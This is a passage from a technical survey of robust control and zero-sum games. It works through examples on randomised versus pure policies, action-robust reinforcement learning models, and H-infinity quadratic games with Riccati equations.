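This can be lower than the worst case of every single action, because there may be no single p that is bad for all of them. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed that randomising can help in the state-rectangular case. According to *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), they gave an example in which every optimal policy randomises. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) reports that they also found a way to compute an optimal randomised policy in polynomial time.

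Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses a small example throughout. From the start state, action a₁ leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise. Action a₂ leads to the good state with probability 1 − p. The process then returns to the start. If a visit to the bad state costs 1 and the protagonist takes a₁ with probability x, the expected cost of one round, ignoring discounting, is

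x(1 − p) + (1 − x)p.

A protagonist who always takes a₁ loses 1 when p = 0, and one who always takes a₂ loses 1 when p = 1. Taking each action half the time gives an average loss of ½ whatever p is. If the disturbance could see the action before choosing p, every policy would have a worst-case loss of 1.

Hiding the action from the disturbance helps only a protagonist who randomises. A pure policy gives one action for each state, so a disturbance that knows the policy and the state knows the action too. In this example, the best pure guarantee is 1 whether or not the disturbance can see the action.

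For randomising to help, the actions must also be linked in some way. In Garrido-Merchán's example, action a succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, action b succeeds with probability 0.7, and success is worth 10. If we instead count failure as a loss of 10, the worst-case expected loss is 4 for a and 3 for b. Mixing them gives a worst-case expected loss between 3 and 4, so the protagonist should always take b, even if the disturbance cannot see the action. In Grand-Clément's example, the actions are linked because any p that makes one worse makes the other better.

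The right choice of set depends on the system. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a shop that orders stock to meet uncertain demand. A state-action rectangular disturbance could make demand low whenever the shop orders a lot and high whenever it orders little. Customers do not know how much the shop orders, so the state-rectangular model fits better. In adversarial training, as Garrido-Merchán notes, the designer chooses between the two sets by deciding whether the disturbance network receives the protagonist's action as an input. Long and colleagues made the force on their robot depend on the robot's current state, which corresponds to the state-rectangular case. A controller trained in this way may benefit from randomising.

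Grand-Clément proves that, for a convex and compact state-rectangular set, the min-max and max-min values are equal when the protagonist may randomise. Convexity matters because it lets the disturbance randomise too. If p can only be 0 or 1 in the example, the protagonist can guarantee a cost of ½, but no fixed p guarantees the disturbance more than 0. If p can be anything between 0 and 1, the disturbance can guarantee ½ by choosing p = ½, which is equivalent to tossing a coin between p = 0 and p = 1.

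It also matters whether the disturbance chooses once or repeatedly. If it picks p = 0 or p = 1 at the start and must keep it, the protagonist can learn p from the first round and lose nothing afterwards. If it can pick p again in every round, earlier rounds don't reveal the next choice, and the protagonist can guarantee no better than a loss of ½ per round. Grand-Clément shows that the protagonist never needs memory against a disturbance that sees the state and can choose again at every step. Training against a force that can change at every step is therefore pessimistic when the load is unknown but fixed, because a controller with memory could identify it.

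Finally, the disturbance may have to choose before it sees the current state. Grand-Clément studies this case, in which the disturbance relies on a belief, a probability for each possible state. In one example, the process starts in one of two states with equal probability, and the disturbance can work out the state only after the first step. The controller's best policy chooses action a₁ with probability 5/8 in the first step and ½ afterwards. If reaching the goal counts as a cost of −1 and each step halves later costs, this policy guarantees an expected cost of at most −5/16. The best policy that does not change over time guarantees only −3/10.

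### Holding an action for a whole step

A digital controller reads the state at intervals and holds its action until the next reading. While it holds the action, it cannot react, so even a game that satisfies the Isaacs condition can have a gap when time is divided into steps. Plaksin and Kalev show this with the game

dx/dt = u + v, x(0) = 0, J = x(1)²,

where u and v can only be −1 or 1. The game is separable, so the Isaacs condition holds. The Hamiltonian p(u + v) has a min-max of 0 for every p, so the continuous-time value is V(t, x) = x², which is 0 at the start.

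Now let both players hold their actions for steps of length h. Suppose that one step remains and the state is x. If the protagonist pushes left, the final state is x − 2h or x, depending on the disturbance. If it pushes right, the final state is x or x + 2h. It does best to push towards zero, and the upper value is then

max(|x|, 2h − |x|)².

Going back another step gives the same formula, so it holds for any number of steps. From x = 0, the upper value is 4h². (Plaksin and Kalev give x² + 4h² for the last step, which is correct only at x = 0, but their conclusion needs only that case.)

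For the lower value, the disturbance's best move is to push the state away from zero, and the controller then cancels the push. The lower value is x² for every x, so it is 0 at the starting state x = 0. The gap between the upper and lower values is therefore 4h², so the discrete-time game has no pure saddle point, however short the steps are.

The table gives the upper value from x = 0 for this game and for two others with the same dynamics and actions. The lower value is 0 in every case.

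| Number of steps | h | Final cost x(1)² | Final cost: distance of x(1) from 0 | Running cost (u + v)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 4 |

With either final cost, the gap vanishes as the steps get shorter. With the running cost, the Isaacs condition fails and the gap stays at 4. The gap also remains in the cosine game of the last section.

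An expansion of the squared final cost shows why it behaves differently from the running cost:

(x + h(u + v))² = x² + 2hx(u + v) + h²(u + v)².

The middle term is separable in u and v, so it causes no gap, but the last term contains the product 2h²uv, which can. When x is at least h away from zero, the middle term outweighs the last one and the step has a saddle point. At x = 0 the middle term disappears, leaving the one-step game with cost (u + v)², multiplied by h². The disturbance can gain from this only once, because the controller can undo each push in the next step.

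With the running cost, each step adds h(u + v)² to the total. The disturbance gains 4h in every step and the protagonist cannot undo this later, so the gains over 1/h steps add up to 4.

Allowing intermediate forces reduces the discrete-time gap but does not remove it. If both sides can use any force between −1 and 1, the protagonist can choose u = 0 at x = 0. With the squared final cost, this lowers the upper value from 4h² to h², and the lower value is still 0.

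The gap also limits training, because no pair of pure policies can have an exploitability below it. But with 100 steps and forces of −1 or 1, the gap in the squared-cost game is only 0.0004, which would probably be too small to notice among the other errors of a training run.

### One Q-function for two Bellman equations

Many learning algorithms estimate a Q-function. In a game, Q(t, x, u, v) is the cost of taking actions u and v for one step from state x and then playing on. With steps of length h, the next state is x′ = x + hf(t, x, u, v). The Q-function for the upper value satisfies the Bellman equation

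Q⁺(t, x, u, v) = hℓ(t, x, u, v) + min_u′ max_v′ Q⁺(t + h, x′, u′, v′).

The Q-function for the lower value, Q⁻, satisfies the same equation with max-min in place of min-max. In general it differs from the Q-function for the upper value, so the two players cannot learn from a shared one. With the running cost (u + v)² and actions of −1 or 1, the two functions differ by 4 times the time remaining after the step, for any h.

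Plaksin and Kalev's Theorem 4.1 assumes that the Isaacs condition holds and the value function V is continuously differentiable. Then for any bounded region of states and any ε > 0, once the steps are short enough, a single continuous function Q satisfies both Bellman equations in that region with an error of at most εh per step. If the dynamics and running cost are separable, Q is also the sum of a term in u and a term in v.

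The proof constructs Q from the value function:

Q(t, x, u, v) = V(t, x) + h[∂V/∂t + H(t, x, ∇V, u, v)].

By the Isaacs equation, the bracket has a min-max of 0, and under the Isaacs condition its max-min is 0 too. Both the min-max and the max-min of Q are therefore V(t, x), so the right-hand sides of the two Bellman equations are both hℓ + V(t + h, x′). Subtracting this from Q cancels the running cost and leaves

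V(t, x) + h ∂V/∂t + h∇V · f − V(t + h, x′).

This is the first-order expansion error from the last section, which is at most εh for short enough steps.

In the game with cost x(1)², V = x² and the construction gives Q = x² + 2hx(u + v). The exact cost after one step is (x + h(u + v))². The error is therefore h²(u + v)², which is at most 4h², so ε can be 4h. For 100 steps, the general bound εT on how far the resulting policies can fall short of the value is 0.04, while the protagonist's actual guarantee is 0.0004. The general bound is looser because it adds up the largest possible error in every step, whereas in this game the protagonist can correct all but the last error.

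Plaksin and Kalev based two learning algorithms on this result, but their experiments do not fully meet its conditions. Five of their test games come from the literature on differential games, and each has a final cost that depends on a distance, which has a kink at zero. V equals this cost at the final time, so it is not differentiable everywhere. The table above suggests that the gap can still vanish despite a kink, as it does for the distance cost, though only in proportion to h.

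The theorem does not specify how short the control steps must be, and the experiments use steps of 0.2 to 1 units of time. In the game with cost x(1)², a step of 0.2 leaves a gap of 0.16.

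## Disturbances that enter through the actuator

In the games so far, the disturbance has had its own input to the system, such as a push on the robot's body. It can also act through the robot's motors, so that they execute a different command from the one the controller gave. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two such models. Both start from an ordinary control problem with one action a, the command that the motors execute. The controller chooses u and the disturbance chooses v from the same set of actions, and a number α between 0 and 1 sets the disturbance's strength.

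In the probabilistic model, the motors execute v with probability α and u otherwise. In the noisy model, they always execute the blend a = (1 − α)u + αv. With commands between −1 and 1 and α = 0.1, the probabilistic disturbance replaces u in one step out of ten on average. The noisy disturbance acts in every step, but it can shift the command by at most 0.1 after the blend scales u down to 90%. Tessler and colleagues compare random takeovers to sudden pushes, and the blend to a constant force, such as extra weight on the robot.

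The two models look similar, but only the probabilistic one always has a pure saddle point.

### Random takeovers

Let c(x, a) be the cost of executing a in state x, and let λ < 1 be the factor by which each step discounts later costs. If V(x′) is the cost still to come from the next state x′, the expected total cost of executing a is

q(x, a) = c(x, a) + λ E[V(x′) | x, a].

When the players choose u and v in the probabilistic model, the expected cost is

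(1 − α) q(x, u) + α q(x, v).

The payoff of this stage game is a term in u plus a term in v, so each player's best action does not depend on what the other does. The protagonist picks the action with the lowest q, and the disturbance picks the one with the highest. If q is continuous and the action set is compact, both actions exist and form a pure saddle point.

To extend this to the whole game, V must be the value that the stage games themselves produce. Define

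(TV)(x) = (1 − α) min_a q(x, a) + α max_a q(x, a).

If two candidates for V differ by at most d in every state, their q functions differ by at most λd. The same bound holds for the minimum, the maximum and their weighted average. Applying T repeatedly therefore converges to a unique function V* with TV* = V*.

Let q be built from V*, and let u*(x) be an action that minimises q and v*(x) one that maximises it. If the protagonist uses u*, the expected value of a step's cost plus λV*(x′) is at most V*(x), whatever the disturbance does. Applying this inequality repeatedly over n steps shows that their expected cost is at most V*(x) minus λⁿ times the expected value of V* at the state reached. The last term vanishes as n grows, so J(u*, v) ≤ V*. The same argument for v* gives V* ≤ J(u, v*), so (u*, v*) is a pure saddle point, even if the players may randomise.

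This is Proposition 1 of Tessler and colleagues, who assume finitely many states, a compact action set, and costs and transition probabilities that vary continuously with the action. The costs can otherwise have any shape.

The result does not require short control steps. The game dx/dt = u + v, by contrast, had a gap for every step length. In that game, the value of the next state could contain a product of u and v. The probabilistic model avoids this because u and v change only the probability of each next state, and expected costs are linear in those probabilities. The later costs therefore split into two terms, as the current ones do.

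The protagonist also has no reason to hide its action by randomising, because in the probabilistic model the v with the highest q is the worst for every u. Randomising helped in Grand-Clément's two-action example because no single disturbance was bad for both actions.

Game theorists call this structure an additive reward, additive transition game. Dutta and Das (2022), in *More on homotopy continuation method and discounted zero-sum stochastic game*, state the general result for finitely many states and actions. If the payoff and every transition probability are each the sum of a term that depends on one player's action and a term that depends on the other's, both players have optimal policies that are pure and depend only on the state. These policies are also optimal for the long-run average payoff.

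The structure also makes the game easier to solve. In the algorithm of Tessler and colleagues, the protagonist computes a full best response to the current disturbance. In each state, the disturbance then switches to the action with the highest q under the current pair of policies. Each round multiplies the largest error in the value by at most λ. Another version moves the disturbance's policy only a fraction η of the way toward that action, which changes the factor to 1 − η + ηλ. In the noisy model, the disturbance's update would require solving a one-step game over random actions in each state.

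*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) uses the same model with a takeover probability of at most ρ, and relates it to uncertainty sets based on total variation distance. The two coincide for a pure policy, because the disturbance can produce any distribution of executed actions in which the protagonist's choice has probability at least 1 − ρ. These are exactly the distributions within total variation distance ρ of the pure policy.

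### Blended commands

In the noisy model, the stage game is q(x, (1 − α)u + αv). It still splits into two terms if q is linear in the executed action, but any curvature can create products. For example,

a² = (1 − α)²u² + 2α(1 − α)uv + α²v².

Proposition 4 of Tessler and colleagues states that in some problems of this kind, the best pure policy guarantees strictly less than the best random one, and that min-max and max-min over pure policies can differ. Their counterexample has a single state and a reward of a² for the protagonist, with actions between −1 and 1. A protagonist that commits first can guarantee (1 − 2α)² if α is at most ½, and nothing if α is larger. A disturbance that commits first can hold the reward down to (1 − α)². The protagonist can guarantee this higher amount without seeing v, by tossing a fair coin between −1 and 1. Its expected reward is then (1 − α)² + α²v², which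 is lowest at v = 0. (The paper prints α²b where its notation should give α²b², but the minimum it states is correct.)

If we turn the reward into a cost of 1 − a², the game can describe a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, where a is how far the robot steps to the side. Stepping left and stepping right are equally good, and staying in the middle is worst. Let α be below ½.

If the protagonist commits to u, the disturbance pushes back towards the middle. The protagonist does best with a full step, u = 1 or u = −1, which leaves the robot at a distance of (1 − α) − α = 1 − 2α. The upper value is therefore

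V⁺ = 1 − (1 − 2α)².

If the disturbance commits to v, the protagonist steps fully in the same direction and ends up at a distance of 1 − α + α|v|. The disturbance does best with v = 0, so that it helps neither side:

V⁻ = 1 − (1 − α)².

The gap between the upper and lower values is α(2 − 3α). At α = 0.1, the upper value is 0.36 and the lower value is 0.19, so the gap is 0.17. The gap is roughly 2α for weak disturbances and reaches its maximum of ⅓ at α = ⅓. Since there is no pure saddle point, players who keep switching to best responses never settle on a pair of strategies.

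A coin toss between the two sides lowers the protagonist's guaranteed cost from 0.36 to 0.19. If the disturbance pushes fully to the right, for example, the robot ends up at 1 or −0.8, with costs of 0 and 0.36. The average is 0.18, so the disturbance does slightly better by not pushing, which gives 0.19. The coin toss and v = 0 form a saddle point in which only the protagonist randomises. If the disturbance could see the toss before acting, it would always push the opposite way, and the cost would return to 0.36.

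Now let the cost be a², so that the robot should stay in the middle. If the protagonist commits to u, the disturbance pushes it further out, so u = 0 is best and the upper value is α². If the disturbance commits to v, the protagonist cancels it with u = −αv/(1 − α), which is within its range because α is below ½. The lower value is therefore 0 and the gap is α², or 0.01 at α = 0.1. (At α = ½, the cost is the (u + v)² of the first section divided by four.)

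In this game, only the disturbance gains by randomising. If it chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability, the expected cost is (1 − α)²u² + α², so it guarantees an expected cost of at least α² instead of 0. The protagonist's best choice is still u = 0.

The gaps differ so much because a different player wants a large |a| in each game. That player has weight 0.9 in the obstacle game and 0.1 in the other. If it chooses its direction by tossing a coin, it guarantees an a² of 0.81 in the obstacle game and 0.01 in the other. If it has to commit to one direction, its opponent can reduce these values to 0.64 and 0.

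### Which player gains by randomising

Let V be the value of the game when both players may randomise. The gap then has two parts:

V⁺ − V⁻ = (V⁺ − V) + (V − V⁻).

The first part is what the protagonist gains by randomising, and the second is what the disturbance gains. The table shows the values for both models at α = 0.1.

| Model | Cost | V⁺ | V | V⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 1 − a² | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
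| Probabilistic | a² | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Noisy | 1 − a² | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Noisy | a² | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

An engineer may prefer a pure policy for other reasons. Grand-Clément points out that a randomised policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to practitioners in fields such as medicine. In the noisy model, restricting the protagonist to a pure policy leaves it 0.17 worse off in the obstacle game and no worse off when the cost is a².

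The shape of the cost in a player's own action determines whether that player can gain. Suppose the protagonist's action set is convex and the cost J(u, v) is convex in u for every v. If the protagonist replaces a random action by its mean ū, then

J(ū, v) ≤ E[J(u, v)] for every v,

by Jensen's inequality. The fixed action ū is at least as good against every disturbance, so the protagonist never needs to randomise. This holds however irregular the cost is in v. Likewise, the disturbance never needs to randomise if its action set is convex and the cost is concave in v for every u. Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley (1949), in *Games with Continuous, Convex Payoff*, studied games of this one-sided kind, where one player's choices form a compact convex set and the other's can be any set.

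The controller can gain by randomising only if the cost is not convex in u, and the disturbance can gain only if the cost is not concave in v. These conditions are not sufficient, because in the probabilistic model neither player gains from randomising, whatever the shape of q.

In the noisy model, a is affine in each player's action, so q has the same kind of curvature in u as in v. If q is convex in a, only the disturbance can gain. If q is concave in a, as in the obstacle game, only the protagonist can. If it is neither, both may gain.

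With more than one step, the condition applies to q, which includes the later costs. *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control* (Shapiro and Li, 2024) considers a game in which the disturbance picks the probability distribution of a random input at each stage. Because the set of distributions is convex, the disturbance can in effect already randomise, so any remaining gap in a stage game is what the protagonist could gain by randomising. The paper proves that, under continuity and compactness assumptions, the protagonist has an optimal pure policy if and only if the stage game has a saddle point at every stage and in every state, given the random inputs so far.

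They also give a condition that is easier to check. An optimal pure policy exists if the action set is convex, the costs are convex in the state and action together, and the next state is an affine function of both for each value of the random input. The value function is then convex at every stage, so q is convex in the protagonist's action. One of their examples is a shop that orders stock, like the one in the last section. Its next stock level is the current level plus the order minus the demand, and the costs of storage and unmet demand are convex. The shop therefore gains nothing by randomising, even though its customers don't see its orders.

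### Obstacle avoidance over many steps

The counterexample favours randomising because it has only one state, which reveals nothing about what the protagonist has done. On a real robot, the state soon shows which way the robot has gone, and the disturbance can respond to that.

Suppose the robot moves sideways for one second with

dx/dt = (1 − α)u + αv, x(0) = 0,

and the cost is 1 − x(1)². Both players hold their actions for steps of length h, and α = 0.1. If the protagonist commits first in each step, it picks a side and pushes fully, while the disturbance pushes back. The robot moves at a net speed of 0.8, so the upper value is 0.36 for any h.

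For the lower value, the disturbance's best policy is to do nothing in the first step, when it does not yet know the side, and to push back from then on. The final distance is 0.9h + 0.8(1 − h) = 0.8 + 0.1h.

| Number of steps | Upper value | Lower value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.3439 | 0.0161 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.3584 | 0.0016 |

The gap between the upper and lower values closes because the lower value rises, so the protagonist no longer benefits from randomising. A coin toss hides the protagonist's choice only during the first step.

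If the cost is instead a running cost of 1 − a² on the executed command, the disturbance learns nothing useful from the state. The protagonist can toss a new coin at each step, and the gap over one second stays at 0.17 however short the steps are. This agrees with the Isaacs condition. Blending keeps the dynamics separable when the executed command enters them affinely, as motor commands usually do, so only the running cost can violate the condition. The most common running cost on commands, an effort penalty, is usually convex, so by itself it gives only the disturbance a reason to randomise.

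Proposition 4 therefore may not matter much for a typical robot. Tessler and colleagues trained deterministic networks for both models, and acknowledge that searching only deterministic policies is suboptimal for the noisy one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) goes further and calls deterministic policy gradients provably suboptimal in the noisy model. The proposition shows this only for some problems, and it is not true when q is convex in the executed action.

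Kamalaruban and colleagues search for a distribution over networks instead, using the noisy model with α = 0.1. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) also adds noise during training to reach a mixed equilibrium. Kamalaruban and colleagues point out that the noisy model covers only changes in the dynamics that a change in the action could imitate, and neither approach removes this limit.

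Another option is to compute the protagonist's worst case directly, without looking for a saddle point. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lets the disturbance add a perturbation of at most ε to each command. This is the noisy model up to scale, since dividing the blend by 1 − α gives u plus a perturbation of at most α/(1 − α). The method trains an extra critic to estimate the cost under the worst perturbation and uses that estimate to improve the policy, without training a network for the disturbance. For deterministic policies, this targets the upper value.

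They also have a version for random policies, but its policy update computes the worst perturbation separately for each action drawn from the policy. In that update the disturbance in effect sees the result of the coin toss, so the protagonist in the obstacle game would gain nothing by tossing the coin.

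## Quadratic costs and unbounded disturbances

In most of the games so far, the disturbance v had a limited range of actions. H-infinity control puts no limit on v but penalizes large values by subtracting γ²v² from the cost J, where γ is the bound the designer wants to guarantee. In their book on H-infinity control, Başar and Bernhard call this a soft-constrained game, because a penalty replaces the hard limit. Since v can be arbitrarily large, the upper or lower value of the game can now be infinite.

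### One step from x = 1

Let the state start at 1 and move to 1 + u + v, with cost

J = (1 + u + v)² + u² − γ²v².

If the protagonist commits to u, write s = 1 + u for the state that would result without a push. The disturbance then maximises

(s + v)² − γ²v² = s² + 2sv + (1 − γ²)v².

When γ² is above 1, the v² term is negative and the best push is v = s/(γ² − 1), which raises the expression to γ²s²/(γ² − 1). Adding u² and minimising over u gives V⁺ = γ²/(2γ² − 1). When γ² is below 1, the v² term is positive and large pushes make the cost arbitrarily high for every u, so V⁺ is infinite. When γ² = 1, the protagonist can choose u = −1, which makes s zero and guarantees a cost of 1.

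If the disturbance commits to v, the protagonist's best reply is u = −(1 + v)/2, and the cost is

(1 + v)²/2 − γ²v².

The coefficient of v² is now ½ − γ², so the lower value is finite if γ² > ½. The lower value is then γ²/(2γ² − 1), the same formula as for the upper value.

| γ² | Lower value | Upper value | Saddle point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | u = −2/3, v = 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | u = −1, v = 1 |
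| 3/4 | 3/2 | infinite | none |
| 1/2 | infinite | infinite | none |

The thresholds 1 and ½ are also the smallest values of γ² that a controller can achieve from x = 0, where the H-infinity requirement is (u + v)² + u² ≤ γ²v² for every v. A controller that commits first must choose u = 0, since any other action violates the requirement at v = 0. This leaves v² ≤ γ²v², so γ² must be at least 1. A controller that sees v first can choose u = −v/2, which reduces the left side to v²/2, so γ² = ½ is enough.

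Between the two thresholds, setting both derivatives of J to zero can give a point that is not a saddle point. At γ² = 3/4, it gives u = −3/2, v = 2 and J = 3/2. Against u = −3/2, however, v = 2 minimizes the cost, and v = 10 raises it to 17.5. Because the derivative is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum, a solver also has to check the sign of the second derivative with respect to v.

Randomising does not help the protagonist, because J is convex in u. The disturbance, however, can choose v = c or v = −c with equal probability. At γ² = 3/4, this guarantees an expected cost of at least ½ + c²/4 without knowing u, and c can be arbitrarily large.

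### The condition for a general stage

For a state with several components, let the next state be x′ = Ax + Bu + Dv. Let the later cost be x′ᵀPx′ and the cost of the step uᵀRu − γ²|v|², with R positive definite and P positive semidefinite. The stage cost is then strictly convex in u. It is strictly concave in v if

γ²I − DᵀPD is positive definite,

and the stage then has exactly one saddle point. If this matrix has a negative eigenvalue, the disturbance can push ever harder in the corresponding direction, and the upper value is infinite. For the lower value, the protagonist's reply adds a term. It is finite if

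γ²I − DᵀPD + DᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPD is positive definite.

In the one-step example, A, B, D, P and R are all 1, so the two conditions are γ² − 1 > 0 and γ² − 1 + ½ > 0.

Mou and Yong (2006) show in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games by a Hilbert Space Method* that for any quadratic cost, including the borderline cases, a saddle point exists if and only if the cost is convex in u and concave in v, and both gradients vanish at some pair of actions. They also show that if u and v have finitely many components, a saddle point exists whenever the upper and lower values are both finite, so a one-step quadratic game with unlimited actions cannot have a finite positive gap between them.

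Real forces are limited, so the gap is finite, but it can still be large. In the example with γ² = 3/4, suppose |v| can be at most c, with c at least 2. The upper value is then 1 + c²/4, and the lower value is still 3/2. For c = 10, the upper value is 26, so the gap is 24.5.

*Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems* (Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings, 2025) drops the penalty on the disturbance and limits its total energy instead. The gap then depends on the initial state. A one-step version has cost (x + u + v)² + u², where x is the initial state, u is the control, and v is the disturbance, which lies between −1 and 1. The gap is (1 − |x|)²/2 when |x| is below 1 and zero otherwise. When |x| is below 1, the controller does best to bring the state to zero, where pushes in either direction are equally harmful. When |x| is above 1, bringing the state all the way to zero takes too much control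 effort, so the most harmful push is always away from zero.

In a two-step example, Mannini and colleagues find a positive gap for starting states between −√3 and √3 and none outside that range. The linear H-infinity controller is optimal within the range. Outside it, the optimal controller is nonlinear and approaches the controller for an undisturbed system as the starting state moves farther away.

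### Riccati blow-up in continuous time

In continuous time, let dx/dt = u + v and

J = x(T)² + ∫₀ᵀ (u² − γ²v²) dt.

The Hamiltonian p(u + v) + u² − γ²v² is separable, so the Isaacs condition holds for every positive γ. But the value theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes compact action sets.

Trying a value function of the form V = P(t)x² in the Isaacs equation gives

dP/dt = (1 − 1/γ²)P², with P(T) = 1.

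This is a Riccati equation, a differential equation that is quadratic in its unknown. Its solution is

1/P = 1 + (1 − 1/γ²)(T − t).

If γ² is at least 1, the right side stays positive for games of any length. If γ² = ½, it is 1 − (T − t), which reaches zero at t = T − 1, where P becomes infinite.

A game that starts at x = 1 and lasts 0.9 time units is just short of this limit, and P(0) is 10. At the saddle point, the protagonist applies a constant force of −10 and the disturbance applies a constant force of 20, so the state moves from 1 to 10. The final cost is 100, the protagonist's effort adds 90, and the penalty on the disturbance subtracts 180, for a total of 10. Increasing the duration to 0.99 raises the total to 100.

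When the game lasts a full unit, even advance knowledge of the disturbance does not keep the cost finite. If the disturbance announces a constant push c, the protagonist's best reply still leaves a cost of

(1 + c)²/2 − c²/2 = ½ + c,

which has no upper limit. Both values are therefore infinite. For a game of length T, both are finite if γ² is above T/(1 + T).

Dividing the game into steps brings the infinite gap back, but only for a range of γ² that narrows as the steps get shorter. If both players hold their actions for steps of length h, the stage cost is

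P(x + hu + hv)² + hu² − hγ²v²,

where P belongs to the end of the step. For a finite upper value, γ² must be at least hP. When γ² is below 1, P grows towards the start of the game, so the first step is the most demanding. Over one unit of time with N steps, the condition works out as γ² ≥ N/(2N − 1), while the lower value is finite for any γ² above ½.

| Number of steps | Smallest γ² with a finite upper value | Lower value finite for γ² above |
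|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.526 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.503 | 0.5 |

With 100 steps, an engineer would have to choose γ² within about 0.003 of the limit to run into the gap.

*Linear Quadratic Zero-Sum Two-Person Differential Games* (Bernhard, 2015) shows that, for general linear systems, a saddle point in feedback policies exists if the matrix Riccati equation has a solution all the way back to the starting time. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In exceptional cases, the solution P becomes infinite at an isolated moment and is positive definite on both sides of it. The feedback gain then becomes infinite too, but the state shrinks fast enough to keep the command finite, and the saddle point still exists.

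### When the actions are fixed in advance

If both players must choose all their actions in advance, as in one version of Goebel's game, a finite upper value requires a larger γ. This is the open-loop game. According to Bernhard, its saddle points depend on a second Riccati equation, which leaves out the term for the protagonist's action. In the example, the solution is

1/P* = 1 − (T − t)/γ²,

so an open-loop saddle point exists if γ² is above T. For T = 1, the threshold is 1, compared with ½ for feedback policies. These are the same numbers as in the one-step game, because holding a constant force is the cheapest way for either player to move the state by a given amount.

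Bernhard also shows that whenever the first Riccati equation has a solution, the protagonist's feedback policy forms a saddle point with a disturbance fixed in advance, so only the protagonist needs feedback.

Zhang, Deng and Xi (2005), in *On the Value of Two-person Zero-sum Linear Quadratic Differential Games*, give an example in which only the lower value is finite:

dx/dt = x + u + v, x(0) = 0, J = ∫₀¹ (u² − v² + 2x²) dt.

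If the disturbance commits first, the controller can choose u = −v, which keeps both x and the cost at zero. When v = 0, no choice of u brings the cost below zero, so the lower value is 0.

Suppose that the protagonist commits to u = 0 and the disturbance pushes with a constant force c. The state is c(eᵗ − 1), and the integral of x² is about 0.758c². The cost is twice this integral minus c², or about 0.52c². Any other u adds only an amount independent of c and a term proportional to c, so the cost still grows without bound as c increases. The open-loop upper value is therefore infinite.

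The same game has a saddle point in feedback policies. The terms for the two players' actions cancel in the Riccati equation, which leaves dP/dt = −2P − 2 with P(1) = 0. The solution, P = e^(2(1 − t)) − 1, stays finite. The gap is infinite only because the protagonist has to plan without observing the state.

Zhang, Deng and Xi prove that open-loop games of this type have a saddle point if and only if both values are finite. As in the one-step case, the gap can therefore be infinite but never finite and positive. Sun (2020), in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, proves the equivalence another way and shows that the Riccati equation also has a solution when both values are finite.

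The result depends on each player paying for its own actions, and on the absence of random noise. Mou and Yong had conjectured that a quadratic game could have two finite but unequal values, and Sun found one:

dx = √t u dt + t v dW, J = E[x(1)² + ∫₀¹ (2tuv − t²v²) dt].

Here W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, and the disturbance controls the strength of the noise. The cost has no term in u alone. The noise raises the expected final cost by exactly the penalty on v, so if u = 0, the expected cost is x(0)² for every v. For any other u, the disturbance can choose v so that the product 2tuv makes the cost arbitrarily high. The upper value is therefore x(0)².

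If the disturbance commits first, the protagonist can choose a u that makes both the average final state and the average of the product term zero. The cost is then 0, and so is the lower value. When x(0) = 1, the gap between the upper and lower values is 1.

### What learning methods assume

Recent learning methods for these games generally assume conditions like the ones above. *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) studies a discrete-time system with unknown matrices and assumes that R_v − B₂ᵀP*B₂ is positive definite, where R_v is the penalty on the disturbance, B₂ is the matrix through which it acts, and P* solves the game's Riccati equation. With R_v = γ²I, this is the stage condition for a saddle point. An engineer cannot check this condition in advance because P* depends on the unknown matrices.

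*Reinforcement Learning Method for Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games in Infinite Horizons* (Wang, 2026) presents algorithms for noisy systems in continuous time, including one that needs no model of the system. The algorithms need a starting controller that keeps the system stable and leaves the disturbance with a finite best response. In an H-infinity problem, this means the designer must already have a controller that achieves the bound γ. The algorithms can then search for the best such controller, but they don't help a designer who doesn't know whether the chosen γ is achievable.

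*Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games* (2026) rewrites the Riccati equation so that the players' feedback gains are the only unknowns. To recover P uniquely from the gains, it makes a different kind of assumption, a condition on the eigenvalues of A, the matrix that governs the system when neither player acts. No system with A = 0 meets this condition, not even dx/dt = u + v. The condition does not involve γ, so it cannot by itself guarantee a saddle point.

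A method that learns a quadratic Q-function can test the stage condition directly by checking that the Q-function's curvature in v is negative. It should repeat this test at every step. In the two-step version of dx/dt = u + v with γ² = 0.6, the last step passes because hP is 0.5, which is below γ². One step earlier, P is 1.5, so hP is 0.75, which is above γ², and the upper value is infinite.

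## When the policy class is restricted

A player's policy class is the set of policies it can use. In the open-loop games of the last section, neither player's class included policies that depend on the state. A neural network also restricts the class, though less visibly. The designer fixes the network's inputs and layers, and training changes only the weights. Changing the class can create or remove a gap between the game's upper and lower values, even when the dynamics and the cost stay the same.

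### Policies and weights

Let μ_θ be the policy that the protagonist's network computes with weights θ, and let ν_ω be the disturbance's policy with weights ω. Training then works with

J(θ, ω) = J(μ_θ, ν_ω).

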